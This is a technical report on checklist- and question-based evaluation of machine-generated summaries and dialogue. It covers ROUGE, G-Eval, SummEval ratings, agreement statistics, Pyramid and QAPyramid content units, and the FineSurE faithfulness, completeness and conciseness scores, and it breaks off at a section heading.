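# Checklist-style evaluation of generated text: how question-based criteria are built and validated

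## Scoring a text by separate questions, and how agreement is measured

Checklist-style evaluation means scoring a text by asking specific questions about it, usually yes-or-no questions, and combining the answers. Researchers use it mostly on text written by language models, such as summaries, conversational replies, and answers to open-ended instructions. Such text has no single correct version, so a person or another model has to judge it. The older method is to ask that person or model for one overall score.

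Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council has voted to close the Weir Street bridge for repairs from 1 March, despite objections from nearby shop owners. A language model summarizes the article: "The council has voted to close the Weir Street bridge for repairs. Shop owners say the closure will hurt trade. The bridge opened in 1889." A reader gives the summary 4 out of 5 for relevance, meaning how well it selects the important content. The reader could have taken off a point for the missing date, for the irrelevant fact about 1889, or for no specific fault, since many people never give a 5.

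A reader can score the same summary by asking whether it states what the council decided, whether it gives the date on which the closure starts, and whether it mentions the shop owners' objection. The answers are yes, no and yes, so the score is two out of three, or 0.67. The separate answers show that the summary lost a point for omitting the date, and a second reader who disputes the score can identify which answer they disagree with.

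This clarity depends on some assumptions. Counting the answers equally gives the date the same weight as the decision. Each question also needs a definite answer, and it may be unclear whether "from early spring" counts as giving the date. Finally, the list has to cover what matters, so whoever writes the questions does much of the judging. No question covered padding, so the sentence about 1889 didn't lower the score, and without the question about the date the same summary would have scored 1.0.

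In this report, a *judge* is a language model prompted to evaluate a text. A *dimension* is a broad quality to be scored, such as relevance, fluency or faithfulness (the degree to which a text says only what its source supports). Each of the three questions above is a *checklist item*. A *rubric*, a term from education, is any written scoring guide. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the task. Holistic rubrics give one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition. A checklist is an atomic rubric. A description of what each mark from 1 to 5 means is also a rubric, but not a checklist.

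### Word overlap and single ratings

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which dates from 2004, was for years the default automatic score for summaries. It counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

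ROUGE recall, the share of the reference that appears in the summary, can be higher for a false summary than for a true one. If the reference is "The council will close the bridge", the false summary "The council will not close the bridge" contains all six reference words, for a ROUGE-1 of 1.0, and four of the five adjacent word pairs, for a ROUGE-2 of 0.8. The true summary "Councillors voted to shut the crossing" shares one word, "the", for a ROUGE-1 of 0.17.

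Flaws in the reference also make ROUGE less reliable. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news articles. The references averaged 3.26 out of 5 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while summaries by Pegasus, a 2019 model, averaged 4.16 and 4.26. Many references were bullet points run together, and some contained clickbait for other articles. High overlap with such a reference is not obviously a good sign, and the same concern applies to any checklist built from a reference.

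The other older approach is to rate the text on a Likert scale, which has a few ordered steps, typically 1 to 5. People can supply the ratings, slowly and at some cost, or a judge can. The best-known method that uses a judge is G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), built on the GPT models of the time. The model is given a prompt that introduces the task and defines one dimension, and it first writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps are to read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. The model then receives the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a number.

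Judges tend to return whole numbers, and often the same one, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore weights each possible mark by the probability that the model gives it:

score = p(1)·1 + p(2)·2 + p(3)·3 + p(4)·4 + p(5)·5

GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 answers. If twelve answers are 3, seven are 4 and one is 5, the score is 3.45.

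That score is finer, but it is still one number per dimension, so a 3.45 doesn't show which sentence needs repair. Song, Su and colleagues (2024) object in *FineSurE* that rating a whole summary doesn't show how many of its sentences contain errors. They also find the usual definitions vague. SummEval defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences", which leaves human and automated raters much to interpret.

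### Three sources of questions, two tests of a score

One source of questions is a reference text. QAPyramid, a method for evaluating summaries, derives them from a reference summary, and FineSurE checks for key facts, which are short sentences, written by people or extracted by a model, that each state one important piece of information. A second source is a general definition of quality. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) breaks a dimension such as fluency into yes-or-no questions that apply to every text of a kind. The third source is the particular request. If a user asks for a polite refusal in under 100 words, the checklist covers politeness and length and needs no reference. FLASK falls between the second and third because it selects the skills relevant to each instruction from a fixed set. Chen and colleagues also list criteria that come from models' past failures and from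 professional standards such as legal statutes.

Whatever the source, the resulting score should agree with careful human judgments of the same texts and with other scores that measure the same quality, especially the score produced when a different judge answers the same questions. Researchers often checked only agreement with people, and Lee and colleagues argue for reporting both. Neither kind of agreement implies the other. Several judges that all favor long answers could agree closely with each other but not with people. A method could also match human opinion well with one judge and poorly with another.

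### SummEval and Topical-Chat

Two collections of human ratings supply the human side of the first test in much of this research. SummEval covers 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each summarized by 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary, which makes 12,800 sets of ratings; the experts had all written on summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis. They rated four dimensions from 1 to 5:

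- coherence, how well the sentences build into an organized whole
- consistency, whether the source supports every statement (another name for faithfulness)
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences
- relevance, the selection of important content, with a penalty for redundancy

Later studies normally use only the expert ratings. The systems date from 2017 to 2019 and make errors typical of that period. For example, one summary of an article about a guardsman's fall contains the words "caught on camera camera camera". A score that ranks such summaries well may not work as well on the smoother output of current models.

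Topical-Chat is a set of conversations between people in which a reply can draw on a supplied fact. In evaluation research, the name usually refers to the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected for it in *USR*. They took 60 conversations and gathered six possible next replies for each: four from one model under different sampling settings, the original human reply, and a new one written by a person. Six dialogue researchers rated the 360 replies, with three rating each reply. They marked whether a reply was understandable and whether it used the supplied fact (0 or 1), how natural and interesting it was and how well it maintained the context (1 to 3), and its overall quality (1 to 5). *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022) renamed four of these qualities naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, and later papers mostly keep those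 names.

### Correlation, text by text and system by system

To compare a score with human ratings, researchers usually compute a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's r measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ does the same using ranks instead. Kendall's τ is the share of text pairs that the score and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

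What goes into the calculation matters as much as the formula. *Summary-level* correlation compares the summaries of one article with each other, then averages the result over all articles. *System-level* correlation first averages each system's scores over all articles and then compares the systems. Take three systems and two articles, and let people rate system A at 5, B at 4 and C at 3 both times:

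| | A | B | C | Spearman's ρ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score, article 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Automatic score, article 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Automatic score, average | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The summary-level correlation is 0.5, but the system-level correlation is 1.0 because the errors on single articles cancel out. The same gap appears in real data. The automatic score that Mehri and Eskenazi proposed reached a correlation of 0.42 on single Topical-Chat replies and 1.0 on systems, though a perfect correlation is easier to reach when there are at most six systems to rank and the human replies are far better than the model's. System-level correlation is the relevant figure for choosing between two models, but it is little help in rejecting individual bad summaries.

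The terminology is not fully settled. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) uses "sample-level" for the correlation averaged over articles and "summary-level" for a single correlation across all summaries of all articles. The pooled correlation also reflects differences between articles, so figures from papers that define a term differently are not comparable.

On SummEval, using the average-over-articles method, Liu and colleagues report a mean Spearman correlation over the four dimensions of 0.19 for ROUGE-1 and 0.51 for G-Eval with GPT-4. ROUGE-1 does best on relevance (0.33) and worst on fluency (0.12), which is roughly what one would expect from counting words. Most of G-Eval's lead comes from the model. Simply asking GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 already reached 0.48, while the full method with the weaker GPT-3.5 reached only 0.40. The choice of statistic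 can also reverse a comparison. Removing the probability weighting lowered G-Eval's Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.514 to 0.502, but raised its Kendall correlation from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ties, which their version of Kendall's τ counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

Decent average agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a judge is fair. In a separate comparison, G-Eval with GPT-4 gave higher average scores to GPT-3.5 summaries than to human-written ones, even among pairs where people had preferred the human summary.

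ROUGE's system-level Kendall correlations on SummEval are higher, at 0.25 for coherence and about 0.53 for consistency, but these figures include pairs of systems that differ widely in quality and are easy to rank. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked only at pairs whose ROUGE scores differed by the small margins common in practice, and its best estimate of the correlation with human judgement was near 0.

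### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge that scores every summary one point below a human rater correlates perfectly with that rater but never gives the same score. For yes-or-no answers, a simpler measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. However, two raters who say yes to nearly everything will have high raw agreement regardless of what they are rating.

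*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce if each rater kept the same proportion of yes answers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each answer yes on 85 of 100 items and agree on 90. By chance, both would say yes on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the items and no on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so chance agreement is 0.745. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

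The same 90% agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how many items the raters pass. If each rater passes half the items, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If each passes 95%, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is just below zero. Checklists often produce high agreement with low kappa because a decent text gets a yes on most items.

Basic kappa handles two raters and treats every disagreement alike, so 4 against 5 counts as heavily as 1 against 5. For this reason, Mehri and Eskenazi reported correlations between their annotators. Two of their six qualities were yes-or-no questions, but that format did not by itself produce agreement. The average correlation between annotators was 0.71 on whether a reply used the supplied fact and 0.51 on whether it was understandable. On PersonaChat, a second set of conversations, the correlation for "understandable" fell to 0.30.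 Nearly every reply there was understandable, and the few exceptions depended on background knowledge that only some annotators had.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. For yes-or-no answers, a disagreement counts as 1. For a numerical scale, the usual choice is the squared difference, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance level. In the example of the two raters who each pass 85%, alpha is also about 0.61.

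SummEval's ratings show that agreement among raters can differ greatly from agreement with a better standard. The crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.49, which is low, though higher than the 0.41 of the experts' first round. After the experts reviewed their largest disagreements and saw each other's scores, their alpha rose to 0.71. The crowd workers' average scores had a correlation close to 0 with the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers' overall impression of a summary pulled their scores on the four dimensions together, a tendency that psychologists call the *halo effect*. For example, the experts gave the summary containing "camera camera camera" 1.7 for fluency and a full 5.0 for consistency, since it was garbled but true, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

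## Writing questions from a reference summary: Pyramid and QAPyramid

A reference summary records someone's decision about what matters in a text, so an evaluator can write questions from it without making that decision again. The best-known way to do this is the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004. Human assessors list every fact in several reference summaries of the same text. They merge differently worded statements of the same fact into one *content unit*, whose weight is the number of references that state it. Then they read the summary under evaluation and mark which units it contains.

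Suppose four people summarize the article about the Weir Street bridge. All four report the decision to close it, three give the date, two mention the shop owners' objections and one mentions the repairs, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A new summary that reports the decision and the objections earns 4 + 2 = 6. Any two units can earn at most 4 + 3 = 7, so the Pyramid score is 6/7, or about 0.86. Each fact's weight is the number of people who independently chose to include it, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

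The method is expensive, and the 2008 and 2009 evaluation campaigns that used it had fewer than 100 examples, with four references each. CNN/DailyMail has more than 10,000 evaluation examples, with one reference each. As Zhang and Bansal (2021) explain in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, a 2019 version called LitePyramid drops the merging and weighting and has crowd workers check a fixed number of units. Using several references still keeps some of the weighting, because a fact found in three references appears three times in the list. With a single reference, every unit counts once, so the list doesn't show which facts other people would also have chosen.

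In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) used single references and tried to make the units smaller and more uniform. Each *atomic content unit* (ACU) is built around one fact that needs no further splitting to be clear. The writer takes one unit from the main clause of each reference sentence, then adds a unit for every other fact, with just enough of the main clause for it to make sense. Crowd workers mark each unit as present or absent in a summary, and the summary's score is the share of units present. The resulting collection, RoSE, contains about 21,800 units and 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems on three datasets. Agreement among the workers, measured by alpha, was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers.

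### Three faults in the units

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *QAPyramid*, object that these units have vague boundaries, allow no partial credit and depend on experts.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues admit in a footnote that "it can be impossible to provide a practical definition" of an atomic fact, so two writers can produce different lists from the same reference. They argue that the comparison should still be fair because every system is scored against the same list. This is only partly convincing, because if the writer splits one sentence into five units and leaves another whole, summaries that cover the split sentence gain an advantage. A second team that writes its own list may also get different scores.

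A unit usually combines a verb with two or more details, and a summary that misses one of them gets no partial credit. For example, one reference in the data reports that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine. A summary of the same article says that the vaccine "took 30 years to develop" but doesn't mention the firm. It gets no credit for the unit "British firm developed the vaccine", although it conveys that somebody developed it.

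Relying on experts takes a lot of time. RoSE had its own researchers write all the units, and collecting them took more than 150 hours of in-house annotation.

### Question-answer pairs for each verb

QAPyramid replaces the units with question-answer pairs in a format from linguistics, *question-answer driven semantic role labeling* (QA-SRL). Semantic role labeling means working out who does what to whom, when and where. The word that states the action, usually a verb, is the *predicate*, and the participants and circumstances are its *arguments*. Older labeling schemes require training in linguistics. QA-SRL, which Luheng He and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses plain questions as the labels. For "The council closed the bridge in March", the pairs are:

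- Who closed something? The council.
- What did someone close? The bridge.
- When did someone close something? In March.

Each question asks for one argument and uses "someone" or "something" in place of the others. The grammar of the sentence largely determines which questions to write, so a person with little training can write them.

Zhang and colleagues applied the format to 500 CNN/DailyMail references for which ACUs already existed. Software found an average of 7.6 predicates per reference. For each predicate, one crowd worker saw the sentence with the verb highlighted and wrote up to five questions, with up to three answers each. Two other workers then judged whether each question was valid and, if it was, answered it. The researchers kept only the question-answer pairs that both verifiers accepted and repeated the process for any verb left with fewer than two. This produced 8,652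 pairs, about 17 per reference, compared with 11 ACUs.

The two verifiers agreed in 90.7% of cases, and in 89.7% of cases both called the question valid. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure is standardized and reproducible. Most questions were evidently acceptable, but the verifiers hardly agreed on which ones were bad. Both rejected the question in only 1% of cases, and only one did in 9.3%, which gives a kappa of about 0.13 if the verifiers were equally strict. Only one worker wrote the questions for each verb, so the study doesn't directly measure whether a second writer would have produced the same ones, which was the original complaint about ACUs.

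To score a summary, three workers decide whether it states or implies each pair, and the majority answer counts. The workers also see the reference, which tells them, for example, that "it" means the vaccine. The researchers could afford to do this for only 50 of the 500 references, using summaries from five models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and five general language models, including GPT-4. The workers made 8,910 presence judgments with an alpha of 0.74, practically the same as for ACUs, although the questions were smaller and crowd workers had written them.

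### The vaccine example

The summary that doesn't name the British firm comes from Pegasus, one of the fine-tuned systems. It gives the vaccine's name, RTS,S, says that it might save millions of lives, and adds that the World Health Organization could recommend it by October. For a shortened version of the reference, the workers answered as follows:

| Verb | Question | Answer in the reference | Present in the summary? |
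|---|---|---|---|
| named | What is named something? | the vaccine | yes |
| named | What is something named? | RTS,S | yes |
| designed | What was designed? | the vaccine | yes |
| designed | What was something designed for? | use in children in Africa | no |
| prevent | What can prevent something? | the vaccine | yes |
| prevent | How many can something prevent? | half of cases | no |
| hail | Who hails something? | experts | no |
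| hail | What does someone hail? | an extraordinary achievement | no |
| developed | What developed something? | a British firm | no |
| developed | What did something develop? | the vaccine | yes |

The summary contains five of the ten pairs, for a score of 0.5, and one of the eight ACUs for the same text, for a score of 0.125. With the complete reference, it contains 10 of 16 pairs (0.63) and 1 of 11 ACUs (0.09).

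The last two rows show the partial credit that QAPyramid was meant to provide. Some of the other points reward very little information, such as the one for "What was designed? The vaccine", which almost any summary of this article would earn. In the complete version, four of the ten QA pairs marked present come from a statement that scientists believe the vaccine could be available by October. The workers who checked the ACUs had marked that statement absent, since the summary mentions only a possible recommendation by then. So part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.09 comes from more generous judging of the QA pairs.

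Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose their examples from summaries whose QAPyramid score was at least 0.2 higher than their ACU score, and they found that finer questions, lenient judgments and repeated credit for the same information all contributed to the difference. Across the whole dataset, the summary contained some but not all of a verb's pairs in 21% of cases. In the rest, it contained all of them or none, so splitting them did not affect whether the verb earned credit.

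### Penalties for length and repetition

The basic QAPyramid score is the fraction of the reference's question-answer pairs that are present in the system's summary. It measures recall, so extra text doesn't lower it, and a system could score 1.0 by copying out the entire article. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had already addressed this by multiplying the ACU score by a penalty for summaries longer than the reference. Zhang and colleagues adopted that penalty and added another for repetition, because language models sometimes repeat the same sentence over and over. Summaries by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, averaged 273 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 58 for the references, and one of them repeats a sentence about a family photo many times.

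The normalized score is:

normalized score = R × L × (pairs present / all pairs)

R = 1 − share of the summary that is repetition

L = exp(min(0, (1 − R × summary length / reference length) / α))

Text counts as repetition if the same passage occurs more than three times in a row. The length penalty L equals 1 when the summary's non-repetitive text is no longer than the reference, and it shrinks as that text grows beyond that length. A larger constant α makes L shrink more slowly.

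For a reference with 50 words and 17 pairs, a summary that contains 12 of the pairs has a basic score of 12/17, or 0.706. If the summary has 100 words with no repetition and α is 6, L is exp((1 − 2)/6), or 0.846, and the normalized score is 0.706 × 0.846, or about 0.60. If half of the 100 words were repetition, R would be 0.5. The remaining 50 words would match the reference in length, so L would be 1 and the normalized score would be 0.706 × 0.5, or about 0.35.

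Zhang and colleagues chose 6 for α only because, among the whole numbers from 1 to 10, it brought the correlation between length and penalized score closest to zero. The correlation was 0.27 without the penalty and −0.01 with it. The penalty therefore removes the advantage of longer summaries in one dataset, whether or not readers would have wanted the extra content. With an α of 1, the 100-word summary in the example would score 0.26 instead of 0.60.

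The penalties also change the ranking of real systems. GPT-4's basic score of 0.55 was the third highest of the ten systems, just behind two versions of BRIO, a model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. After normalization, GPT-4 scored 0.46 and tied for fifth. Llama-3-8B fell from 0.54 to 0.40 and came last.

The basic scores have an advantage over word overlap because they credit a summary for content it expresses in different words. GPT-4 had the lowest ROUGE-2 of all ten systems, at 0.13, compared with 0.24 for BRIO, but it conveyed nearly as many of the reference's question-answer pairs as BRIO did.

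### Automated versions

Checking whether a summary contains a unit is a case of *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Zhang and Bansal used NLI in 2021 to automate Pyramid in two stages. Lite2Pyramid keeps the human-written units, and an NLI model estimates the probability that the summary implies each one. The score is the average of these probabilities, weighted if there are several references. Lite3Pyramid also automates writing the units. Software finds each verb in the reference and forms short sentences by joining the verb and the words before it to each argument after it in turn.

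This works badly on dense sentences. One reference says that the Netherlands midfielder Wesley Sneijder has joined the French club Nice on a free transfer. People wrote five units, including separate units for Sneijder's nationality and position. The software produced two, because the sentence has one verb with two arguments after it. Across 100 one-sentence references from XSum, a collection of very short news summaries, people wrote an average of 4.8 units per reference, while the software produced 2.8.

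The loss lowers the correlation with human Pyramid scores. At summary level on XSum, Lite2Pyramid had a Pearson correlation of 0.74, while Lite3Pyramid had 0.51, slightly below ROUGE-1 at 0.52. The gap was smaller on CNN/DailyMail, where Lite2Pyramid had 0.64, Lite3Pyramid 0.57 and ROUGE-1 0.53. Zhang and Bansal also tested a compromise in which a small model predicts from a sentence's grammar how well the software will handle it, and people write units for the harder half. The correlation was then 0.64 on XSum and 0.62 on CNN/DailyMail, so on CNN/DailyMail half the manual work gave most of the improvement.

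*Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) presents AutoACU, a similar two-stage method for ACUs. One model, trained on the units in RoSE, writes new units, and an NLI model checks them against the summary being evaluated. A faster variant predicts the score directly, without listing individual answers.

For QAPyramid, Zhang and colleagues tested several models, all from 2024 or earlier, on writing the question-answer pairs and on judging whether a summary contains them. The best question writer was QASem, a fairly small model fine-tuned on older QA-SRL data. Its pairs had a ROUGE-L overlap of 79 out of 100 with the human ones, compared with 72 for GPT-4o given five examples. These scores are some indirect evidence that the format is regular enough for models to reproduce. GPT-4o was the best at judging presence, with an F1 score (a combined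 measure of precision and recall) of 85 out of 100. Without examples it scored 79, below the 82 of a much smaller NLI model.

The researchers combined these into two automated scores. SemiAutoQAPyramid uses the human questions and GPT-4o's answers. AutoQAPyramid uses QASem's questions and GPT-4o's answers. The table gives Kendall's τ between several automated scores and the human QAPyramid scores, for all ten systems:

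| Score | Who writes the units or questions | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAutoQAPyramid | people | 0.956 | 0.630 |
| Lite2Pyramid, with ACUs | people | 0.467 | 0.564 |
| AutoQAPyramid | model | 0.733 | 0.549 |
| Lite3Pyramid | software | 0.689 | 0.558 |
| AutoACU | model | 0.511 | 0.476 |
| ROUGE-1 | no units | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| G-Eval (a variant) | no units | 0.422 | 0.366 |

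### Do the automated versions do best?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their two automated scores correlate with QAPyramid better than the alternatives do. SemiAutoQAPyramid has a clear lead, but it has a large built-in advantage because GPT-4o answers the same questions that people answered to produce the human scores used as the standard. Every other method uses different questions or none.

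A comparison within the study suggests how large this advantage is. People had also checked ACUs for the five fine-tuned systems, and at summary level those human ACU scores had a correlation of only 0.435 with the human QAPyramid scores. GPT-4o's answers to the QAPyramid questions reached 0.603 on the same systems. A model using the same questions therefore came closer to the human QAPyramid scores than people using a different list drawn from the same references. Zhang and colleagues accept that the mismatch between protocols lowers the other methods' results, but they consider QAPyramid the more reliable target. These correlations can't show whether it is, because they use the human QAPyramid scores as the standard.

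AutoQAPyramid writes its own questions, which gives it less of an advantage, and its lead is smaller. Ten systems form 45 pairs. AutoQAPyramid put 39 of them in the same order as the human scores, a system-level correlation of 0.733, and Lite3Pyramid did so for 38, a correlation of 0.689. At summary level, Lite3Pyramid is slightly ahead, 0.558 to 0.549. It also ranked the five fine-tuned systems perfectly, while AutoQAPyramid did better on the five general language models. On this evidence the two are tied, even though Lite3Pyramid is several years older and uses much weaker models.

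The standard is also noisy. All ten systems have basic scores between 0.46 and 0.56, measured on 50 articles. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues calculated how often human ACU scores would detect a real difference between two systems. With 50 to 100 articles, the chance reached 80% only when the systems were more than 5 points apart in ROUGE-1 recall. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, it was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500. So the ranking of systems that automated scores are supposed to reproduce is probably partly due to chance.

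Zhang and colleagues also tried AutoQAPyramid on SummEval, where the human ratings don't depend on a reference. Its Pearson correlation with the relevance ratings was 0.27 for systems and 0.06 for individual summaries.

### One reference as the right answer

One possible explanation for the weak correlation on SummEval is that the reference is too narrow. A summary can include other facts that a reader would find just as important, and QAPyramid gives no credit for them. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation and treat the quality of references as a separate problem from the quality of the questions. In practice the two are hard to separate. SummEval's experts rated the CNN/DailyMail references lower for relevance than Pegasus's summaries, yet a reference always scores 1.0 on its own questions and Pegasus scores 0.46.

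The other explanation is that the human ratings are flawed. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had people score summaries with and without a reference, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated. The scores given without a reference closely followed the annotators' general preferences, which didn't depend on the article and favored longer summaries. If SummEval's raters behaved the same way, a low correlation with their ratings is not a serious failure. Several references per article would help settle this by showing how much people differ in what they select. The original Pyramid method used several, but its successors dropped them to save money.

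### Missing verbs and repeated credit

QAPyramid's questions cover only predicates, in practice mostly verbs, and many facts have no predicate of their own. In the sentence about Sneijder, his nationality and position would appear only inside the answer to "Who joined something?". If a reference says that the council voted for the closure "despite objections from shop owners", no verb expresses the objection, so it gets no separate question and is at best part of an answer about the vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding existing question formats for nouns that describe actions, such as "objection", and for relations between clauses, such as cause and contrast.

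The opposite problem occurs when several verbs express one fact. A reference about a lawsuit says that a man wants to prevent his former partner from destroying their frozen embryos. The workers wrote seven pairs for this clause, two for "wants", three for "prevent" and two for "destroying". A summary that mentioned the man's aim got credit for all seven, which made up more than half of its score of 12 out of 20. The ACU list had only two units for the same clause. Duplicate pairs implicitly give a fact more weight because of the reference's grammar rather than the fact's importance.

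Zhang and colleagues propose averaging the answers for each verb and then across verbs, so that many minor arguments can't outweigh the main point. That wouldn't help here, because the clause would still count three times, once per verb. The summary's score would rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63.

The score also does not identify false statements. "Not present" covers both facts the summary omits and facts it gets wrong. A summary that contains every question-answer pair and adds a made-up claim still gets a full score, apart from any length penalty.

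### Later uses, 2025 and 2026

Some later work deals with parts of these problems. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with QAPyramid, looks for false statements by breaking up the generated text instead of the reference. An unsupported detail can then be traced to a particular verb and argument.

*Beyond BLEU* (2026) applies the idea to sign language translation. It takes content units word for word from a reference translation and turns each into a multiple-choice question with the correct answer, four wrong ones and a "not stated" option. The last option separates omissions from errors, which QAPyramid's yes-or-no answers can't do. A unit can be a place, a quantity or a negation, so it doesn't have to contain a verb. In a small human check of 50 units, the extraction missed little content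 but sometimes included words with no content of their own.

Other researchers use content units for purposes besides evaluation. *PreSumm* (2025) uses the ACU scores in RoSE as the standard for a model that predicts how well an article will be summarized before any system summarizes it. *SCURank* (2026) uses content units to rank candidate summaries of the same text, in order to improve the summarizer.

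*Preserving What Matters* (2026) replaces the reference summary with key questions about the original document, though someone still has to choose those questions. A judge decides whether the summary being evaluated gives a reader enough information to answer each one. For every yes, the judge must also list the summary sentences that contain the information, so a person can check the answer.

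## Checking a summary against its source and a list of key facts: FineSurE

QAPyramid can't distinguish an omission from a false statement. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a method for catching false statements. QAGS instead takes its questions from the summary being evaluated and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Different answers suggest an error.

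In one example from the QAGS paper, an article about a rugby match says that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but the summary credits Kevin Sinfield. Software picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions that have these as answers, such as "Who scored their first try of the season?" A second model answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. QAGS scores each pair of answers by the words they share and averages the scores over 20 questions. On CNN/DailyMail, these averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of correctness, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On XSum, whose one-sentence summaries reword the article more heavily, the correlation for QAGS was 0.17.

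Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested different models for each step of this procedure. The most important choices were the model that writes the questions and the one that detects when the source doesn't answer a question. Their best combination improved on earlier question-based methods by 14% on average across six datasets.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses atomic facts instead of questions. It splits a text into short sentences with one piece of information each and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Biographies by the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact has support, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the knowledge source don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps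 these assumptions. Neither version measures what the text leaves out, so a biography consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

### Two prompts, three percentages

FineSurE, by Song and colleagues, checks a summary for false statements and compares it with a list of key facts, so it also measures what the summary leaves out and how much of it is unnecessary. A judge model, GPT-4-turbo in the main tests, performs these two tasks with separate prompts.

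In the first task, the judge reads the source and the summary, sorts each summary sentence into one of nine categories, and gives a one-sentence reason. Two of the categories are "no error" and "other error". The other seven come from Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. In a summary of the Weir Street article, they could look like this:

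| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of context | The source doesn't contain the information | The repairs will cost two million pounds. |
| Entity | A participant or its description | The government has voted to close the bridge. |
| Predicate | The action or relation | The council has voted to widen the bridge. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The bridge will close on 1 May. |
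| Coreference | A pronoun points to the wrong thing or to nothing | Shop owners objected. They then voted for the closure. |
| Linking | The relation between two statements | The council voted for the closure because shop owners objected. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The bridge closure have voted council. |

In the second task, the judge reads the summary, with its sentences numbered, and the list of key facts. Each key fact is a brief sentence that mentions at most two or three entities. For each one, the judge answers yes or no to whether the summary implies it and, if yes, lists the numbers of all the sentences that imply it. The prompt doesn't include the source, and the judge doesn't influence which facts count as important.

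Three scores follow from the two sets of answers:

faithfulness = sentences with no error / all sentences

completeness = key facts matched to at least one sentence / all key facts

conciseness = sentences matched to at least one key fact / all sentences

Song and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence summary checked against a list of four key facts. Only one sentence is free of errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary includes three of the four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences include a key fact, so conciseness is 67%.

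The Weir Street summary gets the same completeness and conciseness if the key facts are the vote, the repairs, the starting date and the shop owners' objection. The summary omits the date, and its sentence about 1889 matches no key fact. The three yes-or-no questions about this summary did not cover that sentence, but it counts as padding in the conciseness score. Because the formula counts sentences, not words, conciseness rises to 100% if the writer moves the detail into the first sentence ("the Weir Street bridge, which opened in 1889"). Repeating a key fact does not lower conciseness either.

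The scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness also have to be read together. A copy of the whole article is faithful and complete but not concise. When their software could not read a model's summary, Song and colleagues treated it as empty and recorded 100% for faithfulness and zero for the other two.

### The human labels in FRANK and REALSumm

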